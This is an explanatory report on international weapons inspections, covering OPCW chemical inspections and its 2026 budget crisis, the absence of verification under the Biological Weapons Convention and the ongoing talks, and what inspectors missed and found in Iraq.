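The number of industry inspections is still below its pre-pandemic level. The OPCW carried out 241 every year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, before rising to 200 in 2024. Sampling fell further, with inspectors taking and analysing samples at 11 sites in 2015, none in 2021 or 2022, and six in 2024.

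On these routine visits, inspectors usually analyse any samples on the spot, using portable instruments and a reference database. By the end of 2024 the database covered 4,711 chemicals with mass spectrometry data, which identify a substance by the masses of its fragments. In suspected attacks, the OPCW sends portions of each sample to at least two outside laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests, so that no single government's chemists decide the result. At the end of 2024, 30 laboratories in 25 countries were qualified to analyse environmental samples such as soil, and 18 in 14 countries were qualified to analyse biomedical samples. This laboratory network is impressive, and states have relied on it most after attacks. At chemical plants, inspectors took samples on only 3% of their visits in 2024.

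### Challenge inspections

States that have suspicions about an undeclared site can use a much stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse.

The accusing state sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, naming the site and the reasons for its concern. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision.

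Once the team arrives, the two sides negotiate the boundary of the area to inspect while inspectors monitor traffic leaving the site. The accused state must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspection may last up to 84 hours. "Managed access" allows the state to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or limiting inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. If the state withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The inspectors report the facts, and the Council decides how to respond.

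No state has asked for such an inspection in the convention's 29 years in force. The Council's power to block an inspection doesn't explain this well, because the voting rule strongly favours the accuser. A lack of suspicion among governments doesn't explain it either. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump should get tough again on chemical weapons states*, accuses five members (Russia, Iran, China, Syria and Burma) of flouting the treaty, and complains that members have not used OPCW inspections rigorously.

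Governments may avoid demanding entry to a rival's military laboratory partly because they expect the rival to demand entry to one of theirs. But this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because countries with few sensitive sites have less to fear and none of them has asked either. They may not have enough intelligence on other countries to know where to look.

Even a government with good intelligence has to consider that the inspectors might find nothing. The accused state could remove evidence in the four and a half days before access, despite the traffic monitoring, and would then have an official report in its favour. The accuser would also have revealed what it knew, and perhaps how it knew it. This explanation fits the record better than retaliation does, because it applies to large and small states alike.

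States also have gentler options. They can ask each other for clarification, or invite the OPCW onto their own territory after an attack, as Ukraine did. Victims understandably prefer an invitation, since it avoids confrontation and produces laboratory results. But it does not give inspectors access to the factory where the weapon came from, so the availability of this option does not explain why no state has challenged a suspected production site.

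The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. In 2024 the training covered negotiating access, collecting samples and interviewing witnesses, and some of these skills are useful in other investigations. The threat of a challenge inspection may also have deterred someone from violating the treaty, though there is no way to know. But each year without a request makes the first one seem a more serious accusation, which gives governments another reason not to make it.

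### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The OPCW's greatest success was in verifying the destruction of declared stockpiles, which resembles the IAEA's work. These stockpiles were known objects in known places, so inspectors could count the munitions, watch them enter a destruction plant and confirm that nothing usable came out.

Eight states declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that has asked the OPCW not to name it. Together they declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and 417,833 unfilled munitions and other items. The most dangerous category, weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, accounted for 70,494 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, and the OPCW could report that all declared stockpiles were gone. The total includes about three tonnes that states withdrew for permitted purposes, such as research.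 Fourteen states also declared 97 chemical weapons factories, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. Inspectors had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons by the end of August 2025, according to an OPCW paper on the website of UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

Stockpile destruction finished 11 years late. The convention gave states ten years from 1997 and allowed an extension of up to five more. Ahmet Uzumcu (2024), who became Director-General in 2010, recalled that there was "no legal basis" for going beyond 2012, although the largest possessors clearly would. After long and sometimes fierce debates, the members let them continue under additional transparency measures. Russia finished in 2017. Local opposition to incineration was one cause of delay in the United States, because the army had to develop other methods for its last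 two sites.

The members were probably right to treat the missed deadline as a delay and not as cheating, because both states with large stockpiles were still spending heavily to destroy them and letting inspectors watch. A stricter response might have followed the treaty more closely, but it would not have sped up the destruction. The verified destruction still covers only the weapons that states declared, and Syria had not declared everything.

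### Japan's abandoned weapons in China

The convention also requires a state to destroy chemical weapons that it left in another country without that country's consent. Japan abandoned large numbers of them in China during the Second World War, many of them buried. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 such items and Japan 153,665. Japan had destroyed 118,620 of them, or 77%, which left about 35,000. The OPCW reports that destruction went faster in 2024 than ever before because of four large detonation chambers at Haerbaling and mobile equipment in Harbin and Wuhan.

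China's delegation complained at a meeting in The Hague in November 2026 that Japan had already missed four deadlines and might miss the next, in 2027, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). It added that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% in 2026. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and its article does not include a Japanese reply, but Japan has been giving its own account to the Executive Council. At a session in early 2026, both countries submitted papers on progress, Japan made a statement and China exercised its right of reply (OPCW, 2026).

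Based on the 2024 total, Japan would need to destroy nearly 12,000 items a year to finish by the end of 2027, even if nobody found any more. Buried weapons, unlike a declared stockpile, have no reliable inventory, so neither government can be sure how many remain.

### The funding crisis of 2026

All this work depends on members paying their dues. The United States, the largest contributor, had paid only about 20% of its 2026 contribution by mid-October, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian report that relays the Washington Post. Later that month, Gregory Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that Washington had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The timing was bad because Syria's new government had begun to help inspectors deal with the old government's weapons.

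On 23 November, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told the annual conference of members that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget. Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, that the organisation might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, put the shortfall at about €20 million and reported that Dallafior said she had ordered every branch of the secretariat to suspend operational activities from 1 December (*禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作*, 2026).

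That sum equals about 60% of what the OPCW had planned to spend on verification in 2026. Its reserve for cash shortages has a target of only €8 million to €9 million. Donations are smaller still. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue, lists one from Denmark in early November of just over €800,000. A late American payment would not fully repair the damage, because the OPCW often cannot use money that arrives too late in the year it was due. The convention's own penalty is mild, since a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

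The members had expected a recovery in 2027. Their 2025 budget decision provisionally set aside €82.0 million for that year, partly to pay for a return to 241 industry inspections, but left the finances open for review. The Executive Council took a decision on a revised draft budget on 7 October 2026, almost seven weeks before Dallafior announced the suspension. The secretariat now plans to use the pause to reconsider its work for 2027, which puts the return to 241 inspections in doubt. Any of the 210 inspections planned for 2026 that teams had not completed by the end of November are also at risk.

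## Why does the biological weapons ban have no inspectors?

The BWC has no inspectors because its negotiators left them out in 1972, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add them. Biology is harder to inspect than nuclear material or chemicals, as opponents of inspections point out. This limits how much inspectors could find, but it does not explain why there are none, since the OPCW inspects chemical plants whose equipment and products are also quite ordinary.

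### What makes biology hard to inspect

The IAEA can investigate 3 kg of missing plutonium because plutonium does not multiply. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) explains that material balances are of little use for microbes, which reproduce and die. Even if a laboratory's collection matches its records, inspectors learn nothing about what someone has grown elsewhere. Biology also has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb.

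Biological weapons are also useful to an army in small amounts. Chemical stockpiles filled large depots, but a biological programme needs far less space, so it is harder to spot from outside.

Biological weapons don't require distinctive equipment either. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the equipment used to make vaccines and medicines could also serve military research. If nuclear inspectors find an undeclared enrichment plant, there are very few innocent explanations for it, whereas there are many for a fermentation tank.

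Finally, defensive research resembles offensive research. Scientists developing a vaccine against a biological weapon, or a detector for it, have to work with the agent itself, and the BWC allows them to. Their laboratory may look much like a weapons programme's, with the same microbes, safety equipment and military secrecy.

Only the first of these problems is unique to biology, and it rules out accounting for material, not inspection. Inspectors could still check whether a site's size, staff, records and safety features fit its stated purpose. Their conclusions would depend more on judgement than the IAEA's do, so an accused government could dispute them more easily.

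### The bargain of 1972

In the 1960s, governments were negotiating over chemical and biological weapons together and making little progress. Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons first. Its 1969 draft treaty would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used them. Later that year, US President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme without waiting for any other country to do the same. His advisers saw little military value in such weapons for a country that had nuclear ones.

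The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. It dropped this demand in 1971 but still would not accept international inspections on its territory. The other negotiators accepted a ban without inspectors because the alternative was no ban, and they dropped the British provision for investigations. A state that suspected another of breaking the ban could consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

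A ban without inspectors was a reasonable bargain if biological weapons were as useless as Nixon's advisers thought, because no country would have much reason to cheat, but it was a bad one if a major power thought they were useful.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of a greatly expanded weapons programme behind work on vaccines and other medical products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and most of its growth came after the Soviet Union joined the treaty.

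In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant and asked for an explanation, but had no right to inspect the site. Outside scientists could not investigate there until 1992. They found that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility on a single day. By then Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had acknowledged that the military was responsible.

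Western governments learned of the programme's scale mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. After private pressure from London and Washington, the Soviet government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied any weapons work and gave medical explanations, but these did not fit the equipment and test facilities the visitors saw.

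Both sides of the argument over inspections can use this history. It shows that a determined government can hide a huge programme for almost two decades, but the treaty it was breaking had no inspectors. When experts finally got inside, they quickly saw that something was wrong, although they had a defector's information to guide them, which an ordinary inspection team might not have.

### The Trilateral Process

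In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits, known as the Trilateral Process, to confirm that the Soviet programme had ended. American and British teams visited civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in Britain and the United States, including facilities of the drug company Pfizer.

Russia, the United States and Britain planned to move on to military sites but could not agree on the rules. Russia wanted equal access to American and British military facilities, while the other two wanted answers about past Soviet biological weapons work before going further. The talks faded in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military biological sites to the other two.

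The visits failed partly because they were reciprocal. Of the three countries, only Russia had just admitted to an illegal programme, but its negotiators could answer every Western request with one of their own, so each visit became something to bargain over. An international inspectorate might have avoided this by choosing sites under rules that applied to everyone. Visits by the Russians also left American drug companies wary of foreign inspectors, which mattered a few years later.

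### From VEREX to a draft protocol

The BWC's members asked government experts whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some worked from a distance, such as declarations, satellite images and surveys of scientific publications. Others required access to a site, such as interviews, audits and sampling.

VEREX concluded in September 1993 that some of these measures would help to strengthen the convention. The experts did not claim that any single measure could distinguish a legal programme from an illegal one, but they considered combinations more promising. If a laboratory declares vaccine research but publishes nothing, buys far more equipment than it needs and keeps visitors away from one building, those facts are more suspicious together than separately. According to CBW Events, nobody has thoroughly examined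 the technical side of BWC verification since then, so the official evidence on what inspectors could detect is 33 years old.

The members set up the Ad Hoc Group to turn these ideas into a binding agreement, and it negotiated from 1995 to 2001. In spring 2001, its Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. The draft protocol would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other work with dangerous agents. A new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, would have made short visits to randomly selected declared sites. If a declaration was unclear, the organisation could have asked for clarification and proposed a visit. Any member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious facility or an alleged attack, subject to the executive council's approval procedures.

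The random visits would have been much less intrusive than an OPCW inspection. The host would have had about two weeks' notice and the final say over what the visitors could see. The visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations, and nobody expected them to uncover a hidden weapons plant.

### The American rejection and the replies to it

On 25 July 2001, the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no redrafting would fix it. He gave three main reasons. He argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter cheating. He also said that its visits would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk, and that the protocol could weaken the export controls that the United States and its allies used to keep sensitive equipment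 from suspected proliferators.

Supporters of the draft replied that it was never meant to provide certainty. They argued that mandatory declarations and the risk of a visit would have forced a cheat to lie in more detail, keep more people quiet and perhaps build a separate secret site. They also thought the danger to secrets was exaggerated, because the host would have controlled access and chemical companies already underwent OPCW inspections. Export decisions would have stayed with national governments. Some supporters added that the United States had pressed for weaker visits before criticizing the draft as weak.

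The same visits can be both too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for honest companies. A cheat could keep inspectors away from the one building that mattered, while a law-abiding company that showed them everything might reveal a valuable process. The reply about access is therefore a strong answer to the concern about secrets, but it makes the first American objection worse, because a cheat could use every right that protects an honest host.

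The timing fed suspicions about American motives. In September 2001, the *New York Times* reported on secret US biodefence projects, one of which had built a small test plant from commercially available equipment. Officials said the work was defensive and legal. It may well have been, but other governments would have had many questions, which the draft protocol would have let them raise.

The United States was not the only obstacle. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who followed the last stages of those talks and now chairs the current ones, recalled that states were still far apart on many fundamental issues. Some developing countries, for example, wanted the protocol to restrict export controls, which Western states would not accept. The talks might therefore have failed even if the United States had supported the protocol in July 2001. But because the group worked by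 consensus, the American refusal was enough to prevent a treaty. CBW Events notes that several delegations wanted to carry on and could have done so under a different rule.

### What states use instead

Without the protocol, BWC members have had to rely on a set of weaker tools.

| Task | Draft protocol of 2001 | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Information about laboratories | Mandatory declarations | Annual returns, which many states do not submit |
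| Visits to declared sites | Random selection by an international body | Occasional visits at the host's invitation |
| Suspicions about a secret site | Investigation by the new organisation | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council |
| Alleged use | Investigation by the new organisation | The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism |

The annual returns, or confidence-building measures, date from 1986, and the members expanded them in 1991. By 9 December 2025, the BWC's office had received that year's returns from 117 of the 189 members (62%), a record for the sixth year in a row (CBW Events attended the announcement). Some of the other 72 probably have little to hide but few staff to complete the forms. Bhutan told the other members in August 2025 that the main obstacle was resources, not political will, and other delegations agreed.

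Even if more states submitted returns, this would not verify compliance, because nobody checks the returns and many are not public. Delegates at the same meeting described them as a way to build trust that cannot be used to assess compliance. The Soviet Union, for example, began submitting returns in 1987, when its weapons programme was at or near its peak. The returns are most useful between states that are honest but suspicious of each other, because a government that can read about a neighbour's new laboratory has less reason to suspect that it is making weapons.

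Peer review goes a step further, because a state invites foreign experts to look at how it carries out the convention. France hosted the first such exercise in 2013. In 2018, Georgia opened a laboratory to foreign experts after Russia had accused it of weapons work, but Russia declined to take part. (In 2022, Russia took a similar complaint about laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council.) These visits can reassure governments that are open to persuasion. However, the host chooses the site and the guests, so a state with a weapons programme would either invite no one or show its guests a different site.

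The Secretary-General's Mechanism is the only one of these tools with real investigators. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, under a procedure that the General Assembly approved in 1987. The UN keeps a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, and assembles a team when it needs one. It sent a team to Syria in 2013 after reports of chemical attacks, and the team confirmed that sarin had been used. The UN has never used the mechanism to investigate an alleged biological attack.

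The mechanism's mandate covers only the use of weapons, so it would not have applied to Biopreparat's laboratories or to Sverdlovsk, where the anthrax came from an accident. Investigators also normally need a state's consent to enter, and they may arrive late because a deliberate outbreak can look like a natural one for some time. Still, several delegations at the BWC talks value the mechanism enough to insist on leaving it unchanged until a full verification system is in force.

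### Would inspections give false assurance?

The most serious argument against inspectors for the Biological Weapons Convention is that a government with a secret programme could pass a few inspections and then present the reports as proof of innocence.

A simple example shows how much a clean report should change anyone's mind. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret biological programme, and that an inspection would detect such a programme 30% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7%:

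**(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07**

After five inspections that found nothing, the probability that a state had a secret programme would fall to about 2%, but only if each inspection had an independent chance of finding the programme. A state that has fooled inspectors once can often fool them again in the same way, so the true figure would be higher. If inspectors also wrongly raised suspicions about 5% of innocent states, only 40% of their warnings would concern a real programme.

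These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for biology, though they suggest that false assurance comes mainly from misreading a report. A clean report that lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to 7% is informative, and a 40% chance that a warning is right would justify a much closer look. But diplomats do not usually treat reports this way. Allies of an accused state would quote the clean report in the Security Council without mentioning the remaining 7%.

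Besides helping to catch cheats, routine visits give governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate and to supervise their own laboratories, as CBW Events points out. They also add to the work of running a secret programme, since its managers need a cover story that will survive specialists' questions. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat suggest that preparing one can be hard. So does Iraq, where UN inspectors exposed a biological programme in the 1990s, though they had far greater powers than any BWC protocol would grant.

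A modest inspection system seems better than none, provided that inspectors report how much they saw and do not certify that a country has no biological weapons. Even then, it would be a poor basis for confidence that no state has them. Each increase in spending would add less confidence in compliance, so governments would have to decide how much verification is enough, a question they have not seriously tried to answer since 2001.

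### The American AI proposal

On 23 September 2025, US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a campaign to make states comply with the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* noted that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification, but found little substance in the proposal. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the other members to worry less about the details and use the political opening. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, quickly welcomed the idea.

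AI could plausibly help with part of the work by comparing a state's annual returns with its scientific publications and purchases, and pointing human analysts to discrepancies. That would revive some of the off-site measures that VEREX studied, and need far fewer staff. But as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues, such a system cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to. It would have no returns to examine from the 72 members that had not submitted one, and a discrepancy would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

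Trust would also be a problem, for two reasons raised in CBW Events. A shared system might need secret national information, which could leak. And if nobody could explain how the system reached its conclusion, an accused government would have an easy reason to reject it.

The United States held an event on the proposal in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, attended, which showed that Washington took the proposal seriously, though many aspects remained unresolved. Since then, the idea seems to have had little effect on the formal negotiations. CBW Events reports on the February and August 2026 sessions describe American positions on verification in some detail but do not mention the AI system.

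### The talks since 2022

Those negotiations take place in a Working Group that the BWC's members created at their December 2022 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said it had broken a 21-year deadlock by putting verification back on the agenda, according to a United Nations transcript. The members gave the group seven topics, including compliance and verification, and 60 days of substantive meetings over four years.

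In August 2025 its members were still discussing basic questions, such as what counts as compliance and how confident they need to be in it. They broadly agreed that any system should begin with national declarations to an international body and should cover laboratories, production plants and collections of pathogens, but they had little detail beyond that. They mainly proposed handing the subject to another group, open to all members, that would meet for 20 days a year. It would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30% of the BWC's annual budget.

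CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported a clear consensus by February 2026 that the 2027 review conference should set up this new group. The members disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted to limit verification to the first two articles of the convention, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise to share peaceful technology. Members also disagreed over whether all verification measures must be legally binding or a binding core could be combined with voluntary ones.

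Members made real progress at the August 2026 session. A Dutch diplomat led small-group talks that produced a compromise on scope, using language from the convention's own ban, and by the end members had accepted almost all of the text on what the new group might cover. They had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5% of the whole draft report. This figure overstates the progress because members had set aside their hardest disputes for later, including whether future bodies must decide everything by consensus. They can also withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identified controls on transfers of biological technology as another deeply contested issue.

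CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority supported the general direction. In December 2025, Russia asked to speak more often than any other delegation, and observers could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was trying to use up the available time. The United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in August 2026, so the resistance is not limited to Iran and Russia.

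The group's tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A proposed science and technology mechanism would provide such a body. Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether to move the work to another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

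Even success would not bring inspectors soon. The review conference, due in 2027 but not yet scheduled, would have to approve the report and could reopen its text. The new group would then have about 80 days of meetings before the following review conference in 2032, and CBW Events expects substantive negotiations only after that. Delegates estimated in December 2025 that a new BWC organisation would take a decade or more to set up once negotiations began. On that schedule, the first inspectors would start work in the 2040s.

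## What did inspectors miss and find in Iraq?

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre twice a year and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with far greater powers uncovered that programme, as well as chemical and biological ones, and supervised the destruction of most of what was left. Iraq is the only country where international inspectors have examined all three kinds of programme. Governments later used gaps in the inspectors' accounts to help argue for a war over weapons that no longer existed.

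### The other buildings at Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared a few facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, including two research reactors. These facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Inspectors checked the nuclear material in them and had no complaints. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium.

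In practice, inspectors at the time verified what a state had declared. The IAEA could in theory demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) argues that it has in effect forfeited this right by hardly ever using it. The agency also had little idea where to look. Kelley, a former inspector in Iraq, says that the United States knew a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing uranium, but that the IAEA did not.

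Iraq's nuclear programme had cost more than $3 billion by 1991, according to Dillon and Baute in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*. Its two main enrichment plants, both unfinished, would together have produced about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Iraq had also kept nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium out of its reports to the IAEA.

Dillon and Baute, who led the IAEA's work in Iraq one after the other, blame the safeguards system rather than the staff who applied it. This view is mostly fair, though convenient for two IAEA officials. Nobody had given the staff the information or access they needed. But Dillon and Baute concede that press reports in the late 1980s should have aroused suspicion.

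Safeguards on the declared material worked a little better. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, as NTI describes. The war interrupted the work, and in May 1991 inspectors found the fuel apparently intact. Inspectors would probably have discovered the diversion eventually through routine accounting, but they visited about every six months and might have found it too late.

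### Inspection after a defeat

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to accept "unconditionally" the destruction or removal of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It was given 15 days to declare what it had. The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and assigned the nuclear programme to the IAEA. The agency set up a special Action Team outside its normal safeguards department.

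Under an agreement with the UN in May, inspectors could enter any site without notice, interview staff, copy records and take samples, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM. Iraq could not choose the inspectors' nationality or limit the length of their visits, and it had to pay for them. By contrast, even a challenge inspection under the CWC gives the accused state several days before it must let the team in.

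The Council also had two ways to put pressure on Iraq. It would lift the embargo on Iraqi exports only when it agreed that Iraq had disarmed, and the coalition that had just won the war could attack again.

Iraq resisted anyway. Its first declaration denied that it had any nuclear material usable in weapons. In June 1991, guards kept an IAEA team out of a military camp where Iraq had taken enrichment equipment, and the equipment was gone when the team got in three days later. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Other inspectors chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. Within two weeks, under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme but still denied that it wanted a bomb.

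In September, inspectors searched two office buildings in Baghdad and found the weapons programme's own reports. When the team refused to give the documents back, Iraqi officials held them in a car park for several days. The inspectors had already smuggled out a progress report on the programme.

Legal rights only partly explain these successes. The teams knew where to go because governments, above all the United States, had given them intelligence. Kelley writes that about 90% of the inspectors on the September raids were American, which later caused trouble.

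By February 1994 the IAEA had removed the last weapons-usable nuclear material from Iraq. It also destroyed or disabled more than 2,500 items of equipment and about 580 tonnes of special metals bought for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under UNSCOM's supervision, Iraq destroyed 22,000 filled and 16,000 empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and more than 3,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making them. By Iraq's count, coalition bombing had destroyed about 5,500 filled munitions, a quarter of the number destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision.

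### The missing growth medium

Inspectors took much longer to understand the biological programme. Iraq at first denied having one, and in August 1991 admitted only to military research. Its main production plant, Al Hakam, was in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraq described it as a civilian plant for vaccines and similar products. The coalition had not bombed it, and it was not on the lists of suspected sites that governments gave to UNSCOM. None of the sites on those lists turned out to be involved in the biological programme.

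UNSCOM first inspected Al Hakam in September 1991 and noticed oddities such as air defences, bunker-like buildings and a weak business case. But samples tested negative, and the inspectors thought the plant's safety features were too poor for work with dangerous microbes. They made only two limited visits over the next two years. Other UN inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs, believing they were chemical bombs when Iraq had made them for biological agents.

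The breakthrough came from import records. In autumn 1994, UNSCOM reviewed its evidence and tried to account for the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired, according to a UN report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Growth medium is a nutrient mixture for growing microbes. Hospitals need some of it, but Iraq had bought far more than hospital use could explain. That December, UNSCOM asked other governments about sales to Iraq, and Israel reportedly supplied records of 10 tons sold by a British company (JTA, a Jewish news agency). By mid-1995 the dispute was about the whereabouts of 17 tonnes, according to Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995).

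The calculation resembles the IAEA's formula for material unaccounted for:

**unexplained medium = imports − civilian use − remaining stock**

Unlike microbes, growth medium does not multiply, so inspectors can count it much as they count uranium. A large shortfall suggests that someone has used it to grow something they have not declared. The method worked in Iraq because the programme was large and had bought its supplies from foreign companies, whose records Iraq could not destroy. The method did not show where the medium had gone, so UNSCOM relied on further inspections and interviews with more than 50 Iraqis for that. This work led UNSCOM to conclude that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong", in words quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry.

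On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. It had no innocent explanation for the missing growth medium, but that was probably not its only reason for the admission. Iraq also badly wanted the embargo lifted, and had said earlier that it could settle the biological questions once UNSCOM closed all the other files.

Five weeks later, on 8 August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq rushed to disclose what he might reveal, blamed him for hiding it, and led inspectors to a large cache of documents at his chicken farm. It admitted that two more civilian sites had made biological agents and that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with these agents. It said it had destroyed all of these weapons in 1991. It also revealed the crash nuclear programme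 and further work on bomb design.

Iraq had already admitted to the biological programme before the defection, but without the defection the inspectors might have taken much longer to learn about the weapons. It also embarrassed the inspectors, and UNSCOM told the Security Council that it would have to revise some of its own assessments.

### The breakdown of 1998

After 1995, inspectors no longer took Iraqi declarations at face value. This was sensible, but Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and said it had destroyed the records too, so it often could not prove its declarations even when they were now true.

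Inspections of the nuclear programme went better. The Action Team eventually collected almost all of the programme's 1,574 technical reports, and in October 1997 the IAEA said it saw no sign that Iraq had kept any practical ability to make nuclear weapons. UNSCOM had no such set of papers for the chemical and biological programmes.

Iraq increasingly treated the inspections as an excuse to prolong sanctions and as a cover for spying. Both suspicions had some basis. After Iraq confessed to its biological programme, the Security Council apparently put off considering whether to lift the oil embargo, according to Aita (1995), in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions*. Iraq had lied for four years and had little claim to a reward, but it learned from the delay that confessing could prolong sanctions. On spying, Kelley says that nearly all the American inspectors on the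 early nuclear teams belonged to the US intelligence community. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* acknowledges a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American influence.

In February 1998 Iraq and the UN agreed on special procedures for inspecting eight presidential sites, and the Security Council warned of the "severest consequences" if Iraq broke its promises (Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* reproduces the texts). In August Iraq demanded that UNSCOM prove Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. The IAEA made some ordinary safeguards visits during that time, but only to check sealed stocks of uranium.

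### How missing items became hidden weapons

Iraq's accounts for its chemical munitions show what the inspectors were left with. These are the rounded figures for January 1991, from UNMOVIC.

| Chemical munitions | Number |
|---|---|
| Left in Iraq, by its own declaration | 28,500 |
| Destroyed under UN supervision | 22,000 |
| Destroyed by coalition bombing, according to Iraq | 5,500 |
| Destroyed by Iraq on its own, according to Iraq | 500 |
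| Lost, according to Iraq | 500 |

The numbers add up, but inspectors could only partly verify what the bombing and Iraq itself had destroyed. The opening figure was also in doubt. Iraq said it had used about 101,000 chemical munitions in the 1980s, mostly in its war with Iran. In 1998 an inspector found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than it declared, but Iraqi officials took it away. If the document was right, Iraq might have had up to 6,000 more bombs in 1991 than the table shows.

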